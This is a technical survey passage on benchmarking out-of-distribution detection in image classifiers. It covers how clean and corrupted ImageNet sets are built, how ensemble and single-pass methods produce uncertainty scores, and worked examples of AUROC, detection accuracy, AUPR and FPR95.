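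A researcher can check for both problems by making "severity 0" copies, which go through the same resizing, cropping and saving as the corrupted images but without the corruption. The AUROC for these copies against the ordinary clean images should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the processing alone is detectable, and the severity 0 copies make a better clean half than the ordinary images. *From Risk to Uncertainty* avoids the problem by blurring the images first and then applying the same transformations as it does to the clean ones.

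A mismatch can also lower the AUROC. *Novelty Detection via Blurring* (Choi and Chung, 2019) blurred CIFAR-10 images by splitting each color channel into a sum of simple patterns and dropping the weakest. It tested a generative model and a method called random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another and the size of its error serves as the uncertainty score. Both detectors assigned lower uncertainty to the blurred images than to the originals. With detectors like these, accidentally smoothing the outlier half would make the outliers look more familiar and lower the AUROC.

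Choi and Chung then trained a detector to tell original images from blurred ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of house-number images it rejected rose from 0.8% to 96.9%. Training on blurred copies can evidently help, but blurred images then can't test how the detector handles a corruption it wasn't trained on.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 to both the familiar images and the outliers, so corruption can't be used to tell them apart. A detector that merely reacts to blur will flag both groups, and it has to find some other difference to do well.

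### The constructions side by side

The studies differ in nearly every choice:

| Study | Clean half | Outlier half |
|---|---|---|
| Mucsányi and colleagues | ImageNet validation images | An equal number of copies, all corruptions pooled, severity 2 |
| Krishnan and Tickoo | 50,000 ImageNet validation images | 50,000 copies with Gaussian blur, severity 5; fifteen other corruptions in separate tests |
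| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet validation images | Eight blur and digital corruptions, each severity separately |
| *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* | 45,000 ImageNet validation images | Copies of the same images, sixteen corruptions, five severities |
| *From Risk to Uncertainty* | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Copies with mild Gaussian blur |
| *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* | CIFAR-10 | Nineteen corruptions, each severity separately |
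| *The Signal in the Noise* | CIFAR-10 | One corruption at a time, all severities pooled |
| *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* | Familiar images, corrupted at severity 5 | Outliers with the same corruptions at severity 5 |

Krishnan and Tickoo's main test is the only one whose outliers are all blurred ImageNet images. It uses Gaussian blur at the strongest setting, so the AUROC of 0.934 for an ordinary network is weak evidence of how well the network would detect a slightly unfocused photograph.

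### Held-out classes instead of corruptions

In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) call it "simplistic" to test with outliers made by handcrafted changes, such as blur or noise, or taken from a second dataset. They argue that such tests teach little about uncertainty in the real world.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's alternative, ImageNot, takes both the familiar images and the outliers from ImageNet, but from different classes. They used a trained ResNet-18 to compute the average features of each of the 1,000 classes. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of classes until it had built a tree, with similar-looking classes on neighboring branches. They took 266 familiar classes from one side of the tree's root and 266 outlier classes from the other. The classifier trains only on the familiar classes. With fifty validation images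 per class, each half of the test has 13,300 images.

Both halves of ImageNot come from the same collection of photographs and go through the same processing, so differences in resolution or compression do little to help a detector tell them apart. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz contrast this with ImageNet-O, an earlier set of unseen classes whose images, they say, have distinct statistics that a classifier can easily pick up. Every outlier in ImageNot also belongs to a class that the network never trained on, so rejecting it cannot discard a correct prediction.

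ImageNot also has drawbacks. Researchers have to train a new network on the 266 classes, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier has already trained on the outliers. And since the classes are split at the root of the tree, the outlier classes probably look quite different from the familiar ones, which should make them easier to tell apart than similar classes such as fur seals and sea lions.

ImageNot is easy to distinguish from ImageNet-C, but the name of another benchmark, C-OOD, is more confusing because its C stands for "class". C-OOD grades unseen classes by how hard they are to detect and contains no corrupted images, so its results are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C.

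### Errors in the clean half

Some clean validation images are not familiar, although the test also assumes that they all are. In the ReImageNet project, annotators relabeled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined these more closely in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Two annotators judged each image separately, using an AI model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image got a verdict only if all three agreed.

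| Verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| Shows an identifiable object, but no ImageNet class | 655 |
| Shows an ImageNet class after all | 962 |
| Ambiguous | 980 |

One of the 655 images shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but the original dataset labels it as an electric ray. Just over half of the 655 show something closely related to the labeled class, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument.

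Ordinary labeling mistakes don't affect a corruption test, because the test ignores class labels. An image of one dog breed labeled as another is still a familiar kind of image. The 655 images do affect the test, because they show unfamiliar objects but are counted as inliers. For example, the test penalizes a detector for correctly rejecting the clean photograph of the Denison barb.

The error also affects the outlier half, because ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each of these photographs, or 49,125 files in all. The test correctly counts these files as outliers, but they are not corrupted images of a known class. A detector that rejects one may be reacting to the fish in the photograph rather than the blur.

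The effect on the score is small but not always negligible. The 655 images are 1.3% of the clean half, so they can lower an AUROC by at most 0.013, and only if the detector ranks all of them above every corrupted image. In practice they lower it by less, because most of them resemble images the network was trained on. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detection methods with a ResNet-50, and even the best accepted 80% of the 655 at the threshold that accepts 95% of proper ImageNet images. Still, some published differences are smaller than 0.013. In Krishnan and Tickoo's test, temperature scaling, which rescales the logits, improved the ordinary network's AUROC by 0.0035.

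The 980 ambiguous images may matter more for blur than for other corruptions, since the annotators also used that label for images too degraded to judge. A photograph that was blurry to begin with counts as clean, so a detector is penalized for giving it high uncertainty. Choi and Chung found that, among the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, their blur-trained detector tended to give the highest uncertainty to blurry or hardly recognizable ones.

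Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 unfamiliar images and the 980 ambiguous ones from their clean set, which left 48,365. The same list would work for a corruption test if the researcher also removed every corrupted copy of those 1,635 photographs.

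## How a network's uncertainty becomes a rejection score

Researchers need an uncertainty score for each clean and corrupted image. The simplest scores come from a single network's predicted probabilities. Krishnan and Tickoo used the entropy of these probabilities, and another option is one minus the largest probability. Neither score separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. To get an epistemic score, most methods collect several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ.

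### Several predictions for one image

The members of a *deep ensemble* share a design but are trained separately from different random starting weights, so they reach somewhat different solutions. Mucsányi and colleagues used five members, which takes five times the training and five times the computation per image. A *shallow ensemble* takes less of both because its members share most of the network and differ only in their final layers.

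*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's internal values at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the image through the network several times, so each run gives a slightly different prediction. The amount of variation depends on the settings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) applies dropout only before the final layer, at a rate of 50%. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) applies it throughout the network, at a rate of 20%.

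The *Laplace approximation* also starts from one trained network. The more steeply the training loss rises when a weight changes, the narrower the range of values for that weight that fit the data well. The method represents this range with a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each set of weights drawn from the Gaussian gives one prediction. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the full matrix would have more than 600 trillion entries. Mucsányi et al. and Hofman et al. therefore apply the method only to the final layer, with a simplified matrix.

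All three methods produce a set of predictions for each image. Below, "member" means any one of these predictions, whether it comes from a separate network, a dropout run or a draw of weights.

### Splitting the entropy

Let p₁, …, p_M be the members' predictions for an image and p̄ their average. The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −(p₍₁₎ ln p₍₁₎ + … + p₍K₎ ln p₍K₎)

where p₍k₎ is the probability of class k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the maximum is 6.91 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The standard decomposition is

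H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual members, and researchers use it as the aleatoric score. They use the remaining term, I, which is the *mutual information* between the predicted class and the choice of member, as the epistemic score.

In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) derive another form of mutual information, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from p̄. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so mutual information is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

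Two members and two classes are enough to show how the parts behave. The values are in nats and rounded.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

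The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row but the top one, so those three rows have the same total entropy, but their mutual information differs. It is large when members confidently predict different classes and tiny when they favor different classes only slightly, as in the bottom row.

Total entropy and mutual information can score a blurred photograph differently. Suppose the blur hides which of two dog breeds the photograph shows, and every member splits its probability evenly between them. Total entropy is high, so a detector that uses it may well reject the image. Mutual information is zero, as it is for a sharp photograph that every member classifies confidently and identically. A detector that uses mutual information can reject a blurred image only if the blur makes the members disagree. If the blur has made the breed impossible to determine, a low epistemic score may be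 correct, but the benchmark counts the image as a missed outlier.

In practice, the two parts are much less independent than the example suggests. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both for twelve methods on ImageNet and found that the rank correlation between them, which is 1 when they rank the images identically, was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet's training data, so the networks have learned less about them. To estimate how much, they compared the disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic values. That correlation was at most 0.45, so they attribute most of the overlap to the decomposition.

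They also tried fourteen ways of turning the same predictions into one number, including entropies, largest probabilities and variances, and used whichever worked best for each method and task. Their ImageNet-C results therefore don't always measure how well mutual information performs.

### Disagreement that an ensemble can miss

Mutual information depends on which networks are in the ensemble. In theory, it should be computed over every possible setting of a network's weights, with settings that explain the training data well counting more. Five networks are a very small sample of these settings, and Schweighofer and colleagues argue that the sample is also biased. Networks first learn the image features that correlate most strongly with the labels, so separately trained networks tend to rely on the same features. Other networks might fit the training data equally well and classify a new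 image differently, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a small three-class problem. For one test point far from the training data, neither a deep ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout produced a model that predicted the third class, although models that predict it can also fit the training data well. Both methods therefore underestimated the epistemic uncertainty. The paper's alternative, QUAM, searches for weights that still fit the training data but change the prediction for a given image. Its drawback is that it needs a new search for each image, whereas an ensemble can use the same models for all of them.

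Blurred images could well expose this weakness. If all the members identify dogs by fur texture, blur removes the same evidence from all of them, and they may keep agreeing for that reason alone.

### Measures based on other losses

Mutual information is one of several ways to measure disagreement. Hofman and colleagues derive a family of measures by treating each member's prediction as a candidate for the true class probabilities. Total uncertainty is the expected loss from predicting the average p̄ when one of the candidates is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the true candidate were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is how much knowing the true candidate would reduce the expected loss.

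The loss determines the measure, and log loss gives mutual information. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The last two columns of the table apply each measure to a pair of members.

| Loss | Epistemic measure | (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) |
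|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Mutual information | 0.495 | 0.063 |
| Brier | Average squared distance from p̄ | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| Zero-one | Average gap between a member's highest probability and the one it gives to p̄'s top class | 0.450 | 0 |

The members in the last column agree on the top class but not on how likely it is. The zero-one measure does not count that difference, so it is zero whenever all members have the same top class.

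Hofman and colleagues tested the measures on an EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They compared 2,000 ImageNet images with the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O, which show classes outside the usual 1,000. They drew twenty predictions per image and averaged the AUROC over three runs.

| Source of the predictions | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.550 |
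| Laplace approximation | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

Log loss did best with both methods. With dropout, the zero-one measure did little better than guessing, probably because dropout before the final layer seldom changes the top class, which would leave many images with scores tied at or near zero. With photographs of house numbers as the outliers, dropout scored 0.969 with log loss, 0.857 with zero-one loss and 0.580 with the Brier loss. All three figures come from the same kind of predictions, so a poor choice of measure can lose most of the information in them.

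The best measure also depends on the task. In the same study, the zero-one measure did best at active learning, where only disagreement about the answer makes a new label useful. Hofman and colleagues warn that AUROC depends on the kind of outlier as well as the quality of the measure. Their ImageNet tests used new classes and other datasets as outliers, not corrupted copies, so they don't show which measure is best for blurred images.

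Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, did include corrupted images, though not ImageNet ones. They trained six kinds of model to classify ships, used corrupted ship images as the outliers and computed six measures from each model's predictions. Average AUROCs for four of the measures were:

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.825 |
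| Label-wise variance | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.851 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | 0.856 |

Label-wise variance is algebraically the same as the Brier measure, so it too was slightly ahead of mutual information here. The Wasserstein measure finds the set of probabilities closest to all the members and adds up the members' distances from it. The generalized Hartley measure replaces the predictions with a range for each class, from the lowest probability any member gives that class to the highest, and measures how much those ranges leave undecided.

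The Hartley measure is impractical for ImageNet because it requires a calculation for every subset of the classes, and 1,000 classes have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The Wasserstein measure doesn't have this problem. Mutual information is a reasonable default for an ImageNet-C test, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best choice.

### How the two parts constrain each other

The decomposition limits how large the epistemic part can be. Christensen and colleagues point out that mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. For five members on ImageNet, the ceiling is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, although total entropy can reach 6.91. Five fully confident members reach this ceiling if they each choose a different class. The decomposition counts any entropy above the ceiling as aleatoric, whatever its cause.

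Mutual information is also limited when the members are confident. Suppose two members have an average prediction of (0.975, 0.025), with a total entropy of 0.117. Mutual information is largest if one member is certain of the first class and the other predicts (0.95, 0.05), and it is then only 0.018. At least 85% of the total therefore counts as aleatoric, even if the cause is a lack of training data.

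More members loosen this limit, because one member can differ more from the others without changing the average as much. For the same average prediction, the epistemic share can be at most 15% with two members, 36% with five and 52% with ten. Christensen and colleagues find that this kind of coupling occurs only where the aleatoric part is at most (ln 2)/M nats for M members, which is 0.139 for five members and 0.069 for ten. They prove the exact boundary for two classes, but for more classes it is a conjecture supported by simulations and the predictions of trained networks.

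A small ensemble tends to understate how much predictions vary, so mutual information rises on average as members are added, even if the networks are otherwise the same. Christensen and colleagues correct for much of this bias by recomputing the value with each member left out in turn. Without such a correction, mutual information from a five-member ensemble isn't directly comparable with that from a twenty-member one.

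### Why epistemic values shrink as networks grow

Large networks often make confident predictions, so the limit on confident members affects them most. Christensen and colleagues trained EfficientNets with 4 to 41 million parameters on two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and treated three classes of each as unfamiliar. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both shrank as the networks grew, but epistemic uncertainty shrank faster, to about 20% of the total in the largest. The larger networks were still better at detecting the unfamiliar classes, and aleatoric uncertainty often worked better for this than epistemic uncertainty did.

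Researchers call this shrinkage *epistemic collapse*. Fellaji and Pennerath had already found it in Bayesian networks, which represent their weights as probability distributions, and warned that it harms OOD detection (*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, 2024). The epistemic score for unfamiliar images falls as the network gets larger, even though a larger network hasn't necessarily learned more about them.

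In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes an explanation that starts with a group of ensembles. If two networks predict (0.95, 0.05) and two predict (0.05, 0.95), the mutual information of the four is 0.495. Pairing each network with one that makes the opposite prediction and averaging each pair gives two ensembles that both predict (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between the pairs is zero. The networks within each pair still disagree, but comparing the pairs' averages can't detect it.

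Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided first into 24 groups of one and eventually into two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information between them fell, and so did the AUROC for detecting house numbers. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch notes that it was as large as the gap between leading methods and simple baselines.

The hypothesis is that a wide network is already a kind of ensemble, because its layers average over many internal parts. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like a group of ensembles, and most of the disagreement would stay inside each network. To test this, Kirsch selected ten overlapping parts of one wide network trained on MNIST, choosing parts that differed as much as possible while still classifying the digits well. The parts recovered much of the mutual information of a real ensemble, but their entropy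 detected unfamiliar images less well than the original network's entropy did. Kirsch concludes that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

Collapse does not necessarily lower the AUROC, which depends only on how images are ranked. If every image's mutual information fell by half, the AUROC would stay the same. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, wider networks had lower mutual information on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the AUROC rose slightly. Kirsch reports, however, that Fellaji and Pennerath found a significant deterioration on CIFAR-10. Collapse is a more immediate problem for anyone who reuses a small network's threshold on a large one, because far fewer images of any kind would exceed it.

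### Scores from a single pass

Some methods compute an epistemic score from one run of one network instead of comparing predictions. Postels, Segu and colleagues call them deterministic uncertainty methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022). Many of them, like EPA, compare an image's features with those of the training images.

The *Mahalanobis* method computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features usually vary around their class average. For a new image with features f(x), the distance to class c is

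d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the smallest distance over all classes is the basis of the score. The matrix puts distances in proportion to normal variation. A difference of 2 contributes 4 to the distance along a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4.

The full method does this in several layers, after slightly altering the image to make unfamiliar inputs stand out. It then uses a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet-C images for this step, which gave their Mahalanobis detector an advantage over the other methods.

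*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU) uses only the layer before the logits and needs no examples of outliers. It fits a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class's features, then sums the Gaussians, weighted by class size, to estimate the density of features in the training data. The epistemic score is the negative logarithm of that density, so it is high for rare features. The entropy of the predicted probabilities is a separate aleatoric score. A blurred dog that leaves the network evenly split between two breeds can therefore still get a high epistemic score if its features are unusual.

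Features can also lose the information that such a score needs. Training doesn't reward a classifier for preserving details that don't help it choose a class, so it may give an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one. Postels and colleagues describe this problem, called *feature collapse*, and the usual remedies. DDU uses *spectral normalization*, which rescales each layer's weights so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between images. Other methods train the network to reconstruct its input from the features, which forces it to keep more information. Detecting blur can conflict with classifying blurred images accurately. A network that gives sharp and blurred images of a dog the same features will classify both equally well, but no score based on those features can separate them.

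*Evidential networks* output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. For each class k, the network produces non-negative evidence e_k. The distribution is a Dirichlet with parameters β_k = e_k + 1, whose sum is S. The predicted probability of class k is β_k / S, and a common uncertainty score is K / S, where K is the number of classes.

| Evidence for two classes | Predicted probabilities | K / S | Mutual information |
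|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.193 |
| 50 and 50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.005 |

An evidential network can thus represent both ignorance and well-supported ambiguity in a single pass, but training it to do so correctly is harder. The original training method rewards evidence for the correct class and penalizes evidence for the others, but it uses only familiar images, so nothing directly trains the network to produce little evidence for a strange one. The penalty is also hard to scale to many classes. Mucsányi and colleagues had to cut its maximum weight from 1 on CIFAR-10 to 0.001 on ImageNet because the network otherwise failed to learn. PostNet, a later variant, ties the evidence for each class to the density of that class's training features, so evidence should fall for images with unusual features.

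Postels and colleagues found that single-pass methods detect unfamiliar inputs well, but that many are poorly calibrated when the images change gradually, so their scores indicate only weakly how accurate the predictions still are. Both results can hold because a method can detect unusual features without indicating whether the classifier can still classify the images correctly.

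## How rejection is scored: AUROC, detection accuracy and AUPR

Researchers score rejection by how well the uncertainty scores separate clean images from corrupted ones. Papers usually report AUROC, detection accuracy and two versions of AUPR, and often FPR95 as well. These metrics measure different things, and some of them change when only the number of corrupted images changes.

Eight images are enough to compute AUROC, detection accuracy and AUPR by hand. Suppose four clean photographs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and their blurred copies score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, in the same order. The detector rejects every image that scores at or above a threshold θ. Let D(θ) be the share of blurred images it rejects and F(θ) the share of clean images it rejects. A good detector has a high D and a low F.

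| θ | Blurred rejected, D | Clean rejected, F | Balanced accuracy | Blurred share of all rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.625 | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | 2/4 | 0 | 0.75 | 2/2 |
| 0.6 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.625 | 3/5 |
| 0.25 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 0.75 | 4/6 |
| 0.2 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 0.625 | 4/7 |
| 0.1 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0.5 | 4/8 |

### AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots D against F as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under it. In the example, the curve's height is 0.5 until F reaches 0.25, 0.75 until F reaches 0.5, and 1 after that. The area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8125.

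Comparing the images in pairs gives the same number. For n clean images and m corrupted ones,

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (n × m)

where W is the number of pairs in which the corrupted image has the higher score and T is the number of ties. The blurred image at 0.25 scores higher than two of the clean images, the one at 0.5 scores higher than three, and the other two score higher than all four. That makes 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.8125.

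*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made AUROC a standard metric for this kind of test. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose it because it doesn't require picking a threshold. They also suggested a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, and 0.5 to 0.6 is a fail.

Detectors with very different faults can have the same AUROC. Suppose a detector gives 90% of the blurred images higher scores than any clean image, and the other 10% lower scores than any clean image. Its AUROC is 0.9. Another detector could also have an AUROC of 0.9 because its scores for all the blurred images overlap a little with its scores for the clean ones. Lowering the threshold slightly would help the second detector catch more blurred images, but it wouldn't help the first.

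### Detection accuracy

Detection accuracy is the best balanced accuracy that any single threshold achieves:

detection accuracy = max over θ of ½ × [D(θ) + 1 − F(θ)]

In the example, the detection accuracy is 0.75, which three thresholds reach. At 0.7, the system keeps every clean image but also keeps half of the blurred ones. At 0.25, it rejects every blurred image but also rejects half of the clean ones. At 0.5, it gets a quarter of each group wrong. Detection accuracy doesn't distinguish between these thresholds, though a user would hardly regard them as equivalent.

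Detection accuracy can't fall below 0.5, because a threshold that rejects every image, or none, already achieves that. A detector that ranks images the wrong way round can therefore score the same as guessing. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used pure noise as the outliers to test an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. The detection accuracy was 0.500, but the AUROC was 0.102, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about real photographs.

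AUROC and detection accuracy also limit each other. If the detection accuracy is a, the ROC curve never rises more than 2a − 1 above the diagonal, though it may fall further below it, and it reaches that height at least once. It follows that

2a − 1 ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 2(1 − a)²

When detection accuracy a is 0.75, AUROC must be between 0.5 and 0.875. Readers can use such limits to check published tables. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.982 and a detection accuracy of 0.767 for a Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-50, tested on images of house numbers. A detection accuracy of 0.767 limits AUROC to at most 0.892. The paper doesn't define detection accuracy, but if it uses the usual definition, at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

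### AUPR-out and AUPR-in

Precision is the share of rejected images that are blurred, listed in the last column of the first table. Recall, or D, is the share of blurred images that the system rejects. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other, and AUPR is the area under it. "AUPR-out" is the AUPR when the outliers are the group to detect.

A common way to compute the area is *average precision*. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the increase in recall since the previous threshold, and adds up the results:

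AUPR = (R₁ − R₀) × P₁ + (R₂ − R₁) × P₂ + …

Here P_k and R_k are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, counting down from the highest score, and R₀ is zero. Recall rises by a quarter at the score of each of the four blurred images, where precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6. AUPR-out is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667) / 4, or about 0.854.

For AUPR-in, the clean images are the group to detect, and the count starts from the lowest score. Accepting images up to each clean score in turn again gives precisions of 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, so AUPR-in is also about 0.854. The two are equal only because this ranking is symmetrical.

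Software can also compute the area by joining the curve's points with straight lines, which gives 0.835 for the same eight scores. The two methods converge as the number of images grows, but on small tests a difference in the second decimal place may come from the software.

### FPR95

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of the inliers. Some papers report its complement, the share of outliers rejected, as "TNR at 95% TPR". If θ₉₅ is the threshold at which F = 0.05,

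FPR95 = 1 − D(θ₉₅)

This is closer than the other metrics to how people use a detector, because the designer can set the threshold from clean images alone.

The example has only four clean photographs, so a system can accept 75% or 100% of them, but not 95%. The software library `detectors` handles this by taking the first threshold that accepts at least 95%. Here that means accepting all four, which requires a threshold above 0.6. The system then also accepts the blurred images at 0.25 and 0.5, so FPR95 is 0.5. This result depends on the one clean photograph at 0.6. If it had scored 0.35, the threshold could have been 0.5 and FPR95 would have been 0.25.

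Larger tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the threshold depends only on the few clean images with the highest scores. With 100 clean images, a threshold that accepts 95 of them is set by the top five, and it might accept 92% or 98% of clean images in general. With the full 50,000, 2,500 images lie above the threshold, and the uncertainty shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point. AUROC uses every pair of images, so it usually varies less on a small test.

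### What the mix of images changes

Pooling ImageNet-C's fifteen main corruptions at one severity gives fifteen outliers for every clean image. To isolate the effect of that ratio, suppose the example had fifteen copies of each blurred image, all with that image's score. The copies don't change how well the detector separates blurred images from clean ones.

| Metric | 4 clean, 4 blurred | Chance | 4 clean, 60 blurred | Chance |
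|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.5 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AUPR-out | 0.854 | 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.9375 |
| AUPR-in | 0.854 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.0625 |

AUROC and detection accuracy stay the same because they use D and F, each of which is a share of a single group. Precision changes because it counts images from both groups together. At a threshold of 0.5, the system now rejects 45 blurred images and one clean one, so precision is 45/46 instead of 3/4. For AUPR-in, accepting the clean photograph at 0.3 means also accepting the fifteen copies at 0.25, so precision at that threshold falls from 3/4 to 3/18.

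The chance level of an AUPR is the fraction of the test set in the group to be detected, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note. In the unbalanced example, random scores would get an AUPR-out of about 0.94, so 0.987 is less impressive than it seems. Adjusting for chance doesn't fully remove the effect of the imbalance. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the balanced example scores 0.71, while the unbalanced one scores 0.78 for AUPR-out and 0.54 for AUPR-in.

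Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore printed the chance level beside every AUPR. In one of their tests, a news classifier had to detect stories on two topics absent from its training data, which made up 4.5% of the test set. AUPR-in was about 1.00, against a chance level of 0.95. AUPR-out was lower, at 0.56, but much further above its chance level of 0.045. Both were computed from the same scores, which gave an AUROC of 0.92.

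Many later papers leave out the chance levels. In *SDE-Net*, Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020) tested five methods on data with about a hundred familiar items for each unfamiliar one. All five had an AUPR-in between 0.990 and 0.997, although their AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and their AUPR-out from 0.011 to 0.213. Kong and colleagues point out that AUPR-out is the better metric for that mix.

The ratio of in-distribution images to outliers also affects how large the gap between two methods appears. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) compares the largest predicted probability with a confidence value that the network learns to produce as an extra output. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 48,925 outliers, the learned value improved AUROC from 0.929 to 0.957. It raised AUPR-in by 0.134 but AUPR-out by only 0.007. A paper that reported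 only one of the AUPRs could therefore make the same improvement look large or negligible.

There is still a good reason to want a metric that depends on the mix. A user may care how many of the rejected images really are bad, and that depends on how common bad images are. If a share π of incoming images is blurred,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives D = 0.75 and F = 0.25. If half the images are blurred, precision is 0.75. If only 1% are, it is about 0.03, so nearly every rejected image is clean. Hendrycks and Gimpel included AUPR for this reason, since AUROC can be high even when false alarms far outnumber correct detections. But the argument works only if the test has a realistic mix of clean and corrupted images. A set with fifteen corrupted images per clean one reflects how ImageNet-C was built, and few real cameras would produce such a mix. For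 a corruption test, it seems better to report AUPR on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images, or to use the formula with a stated value of π.

Ordinary accuracy is even more sensitive than AUPR to the mix of corrupted and clean images. With 60 blurred images and four clean ones, rejecting everything is 93.75% accurate, and the best threshold is 96.9% accurate. Detection accuracy avoids this only because it weights the two groups equally. The detection error function in `detectors` takes the proportion of positive images as an input, so entering the actual proportion makes the result depend on the mix.

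### Detection accuracy and "detection error"

Lee and colleagues give the usual definition of detection accuracy in the appendix of their paper. It is one minus the smallest probability of error over all thresholds, assuming that an image is equally likely to come from either group. Papers don't always credit them. Kong and colleagues, for example, attribute the metric to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who evaluate detectors with AUROC and AUPR and explain why plain accuracy can mislead.

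A few months before Lee and colleagues, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, had introduced a "detection error". Their paper presents ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before using the largest probability as its score. Their detection error also weights the two groups equally, but it fixes the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the inliers:

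detection error = ½ × 0.05 + ½ × FPR95 = 0.025 + ½ × FPR95

This detection error therefore adds no information beyond FPR95. Even a perfect detector has an error of 0.025, and the error can exceed 0.5. In one of their tests, with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and noise as the outliers, scoring images by the largest predicted probability gave a detection error of 0.521 and an AUROC of 0.843. By the inequality above, some other threshold must have had an error of 0.28 or less.

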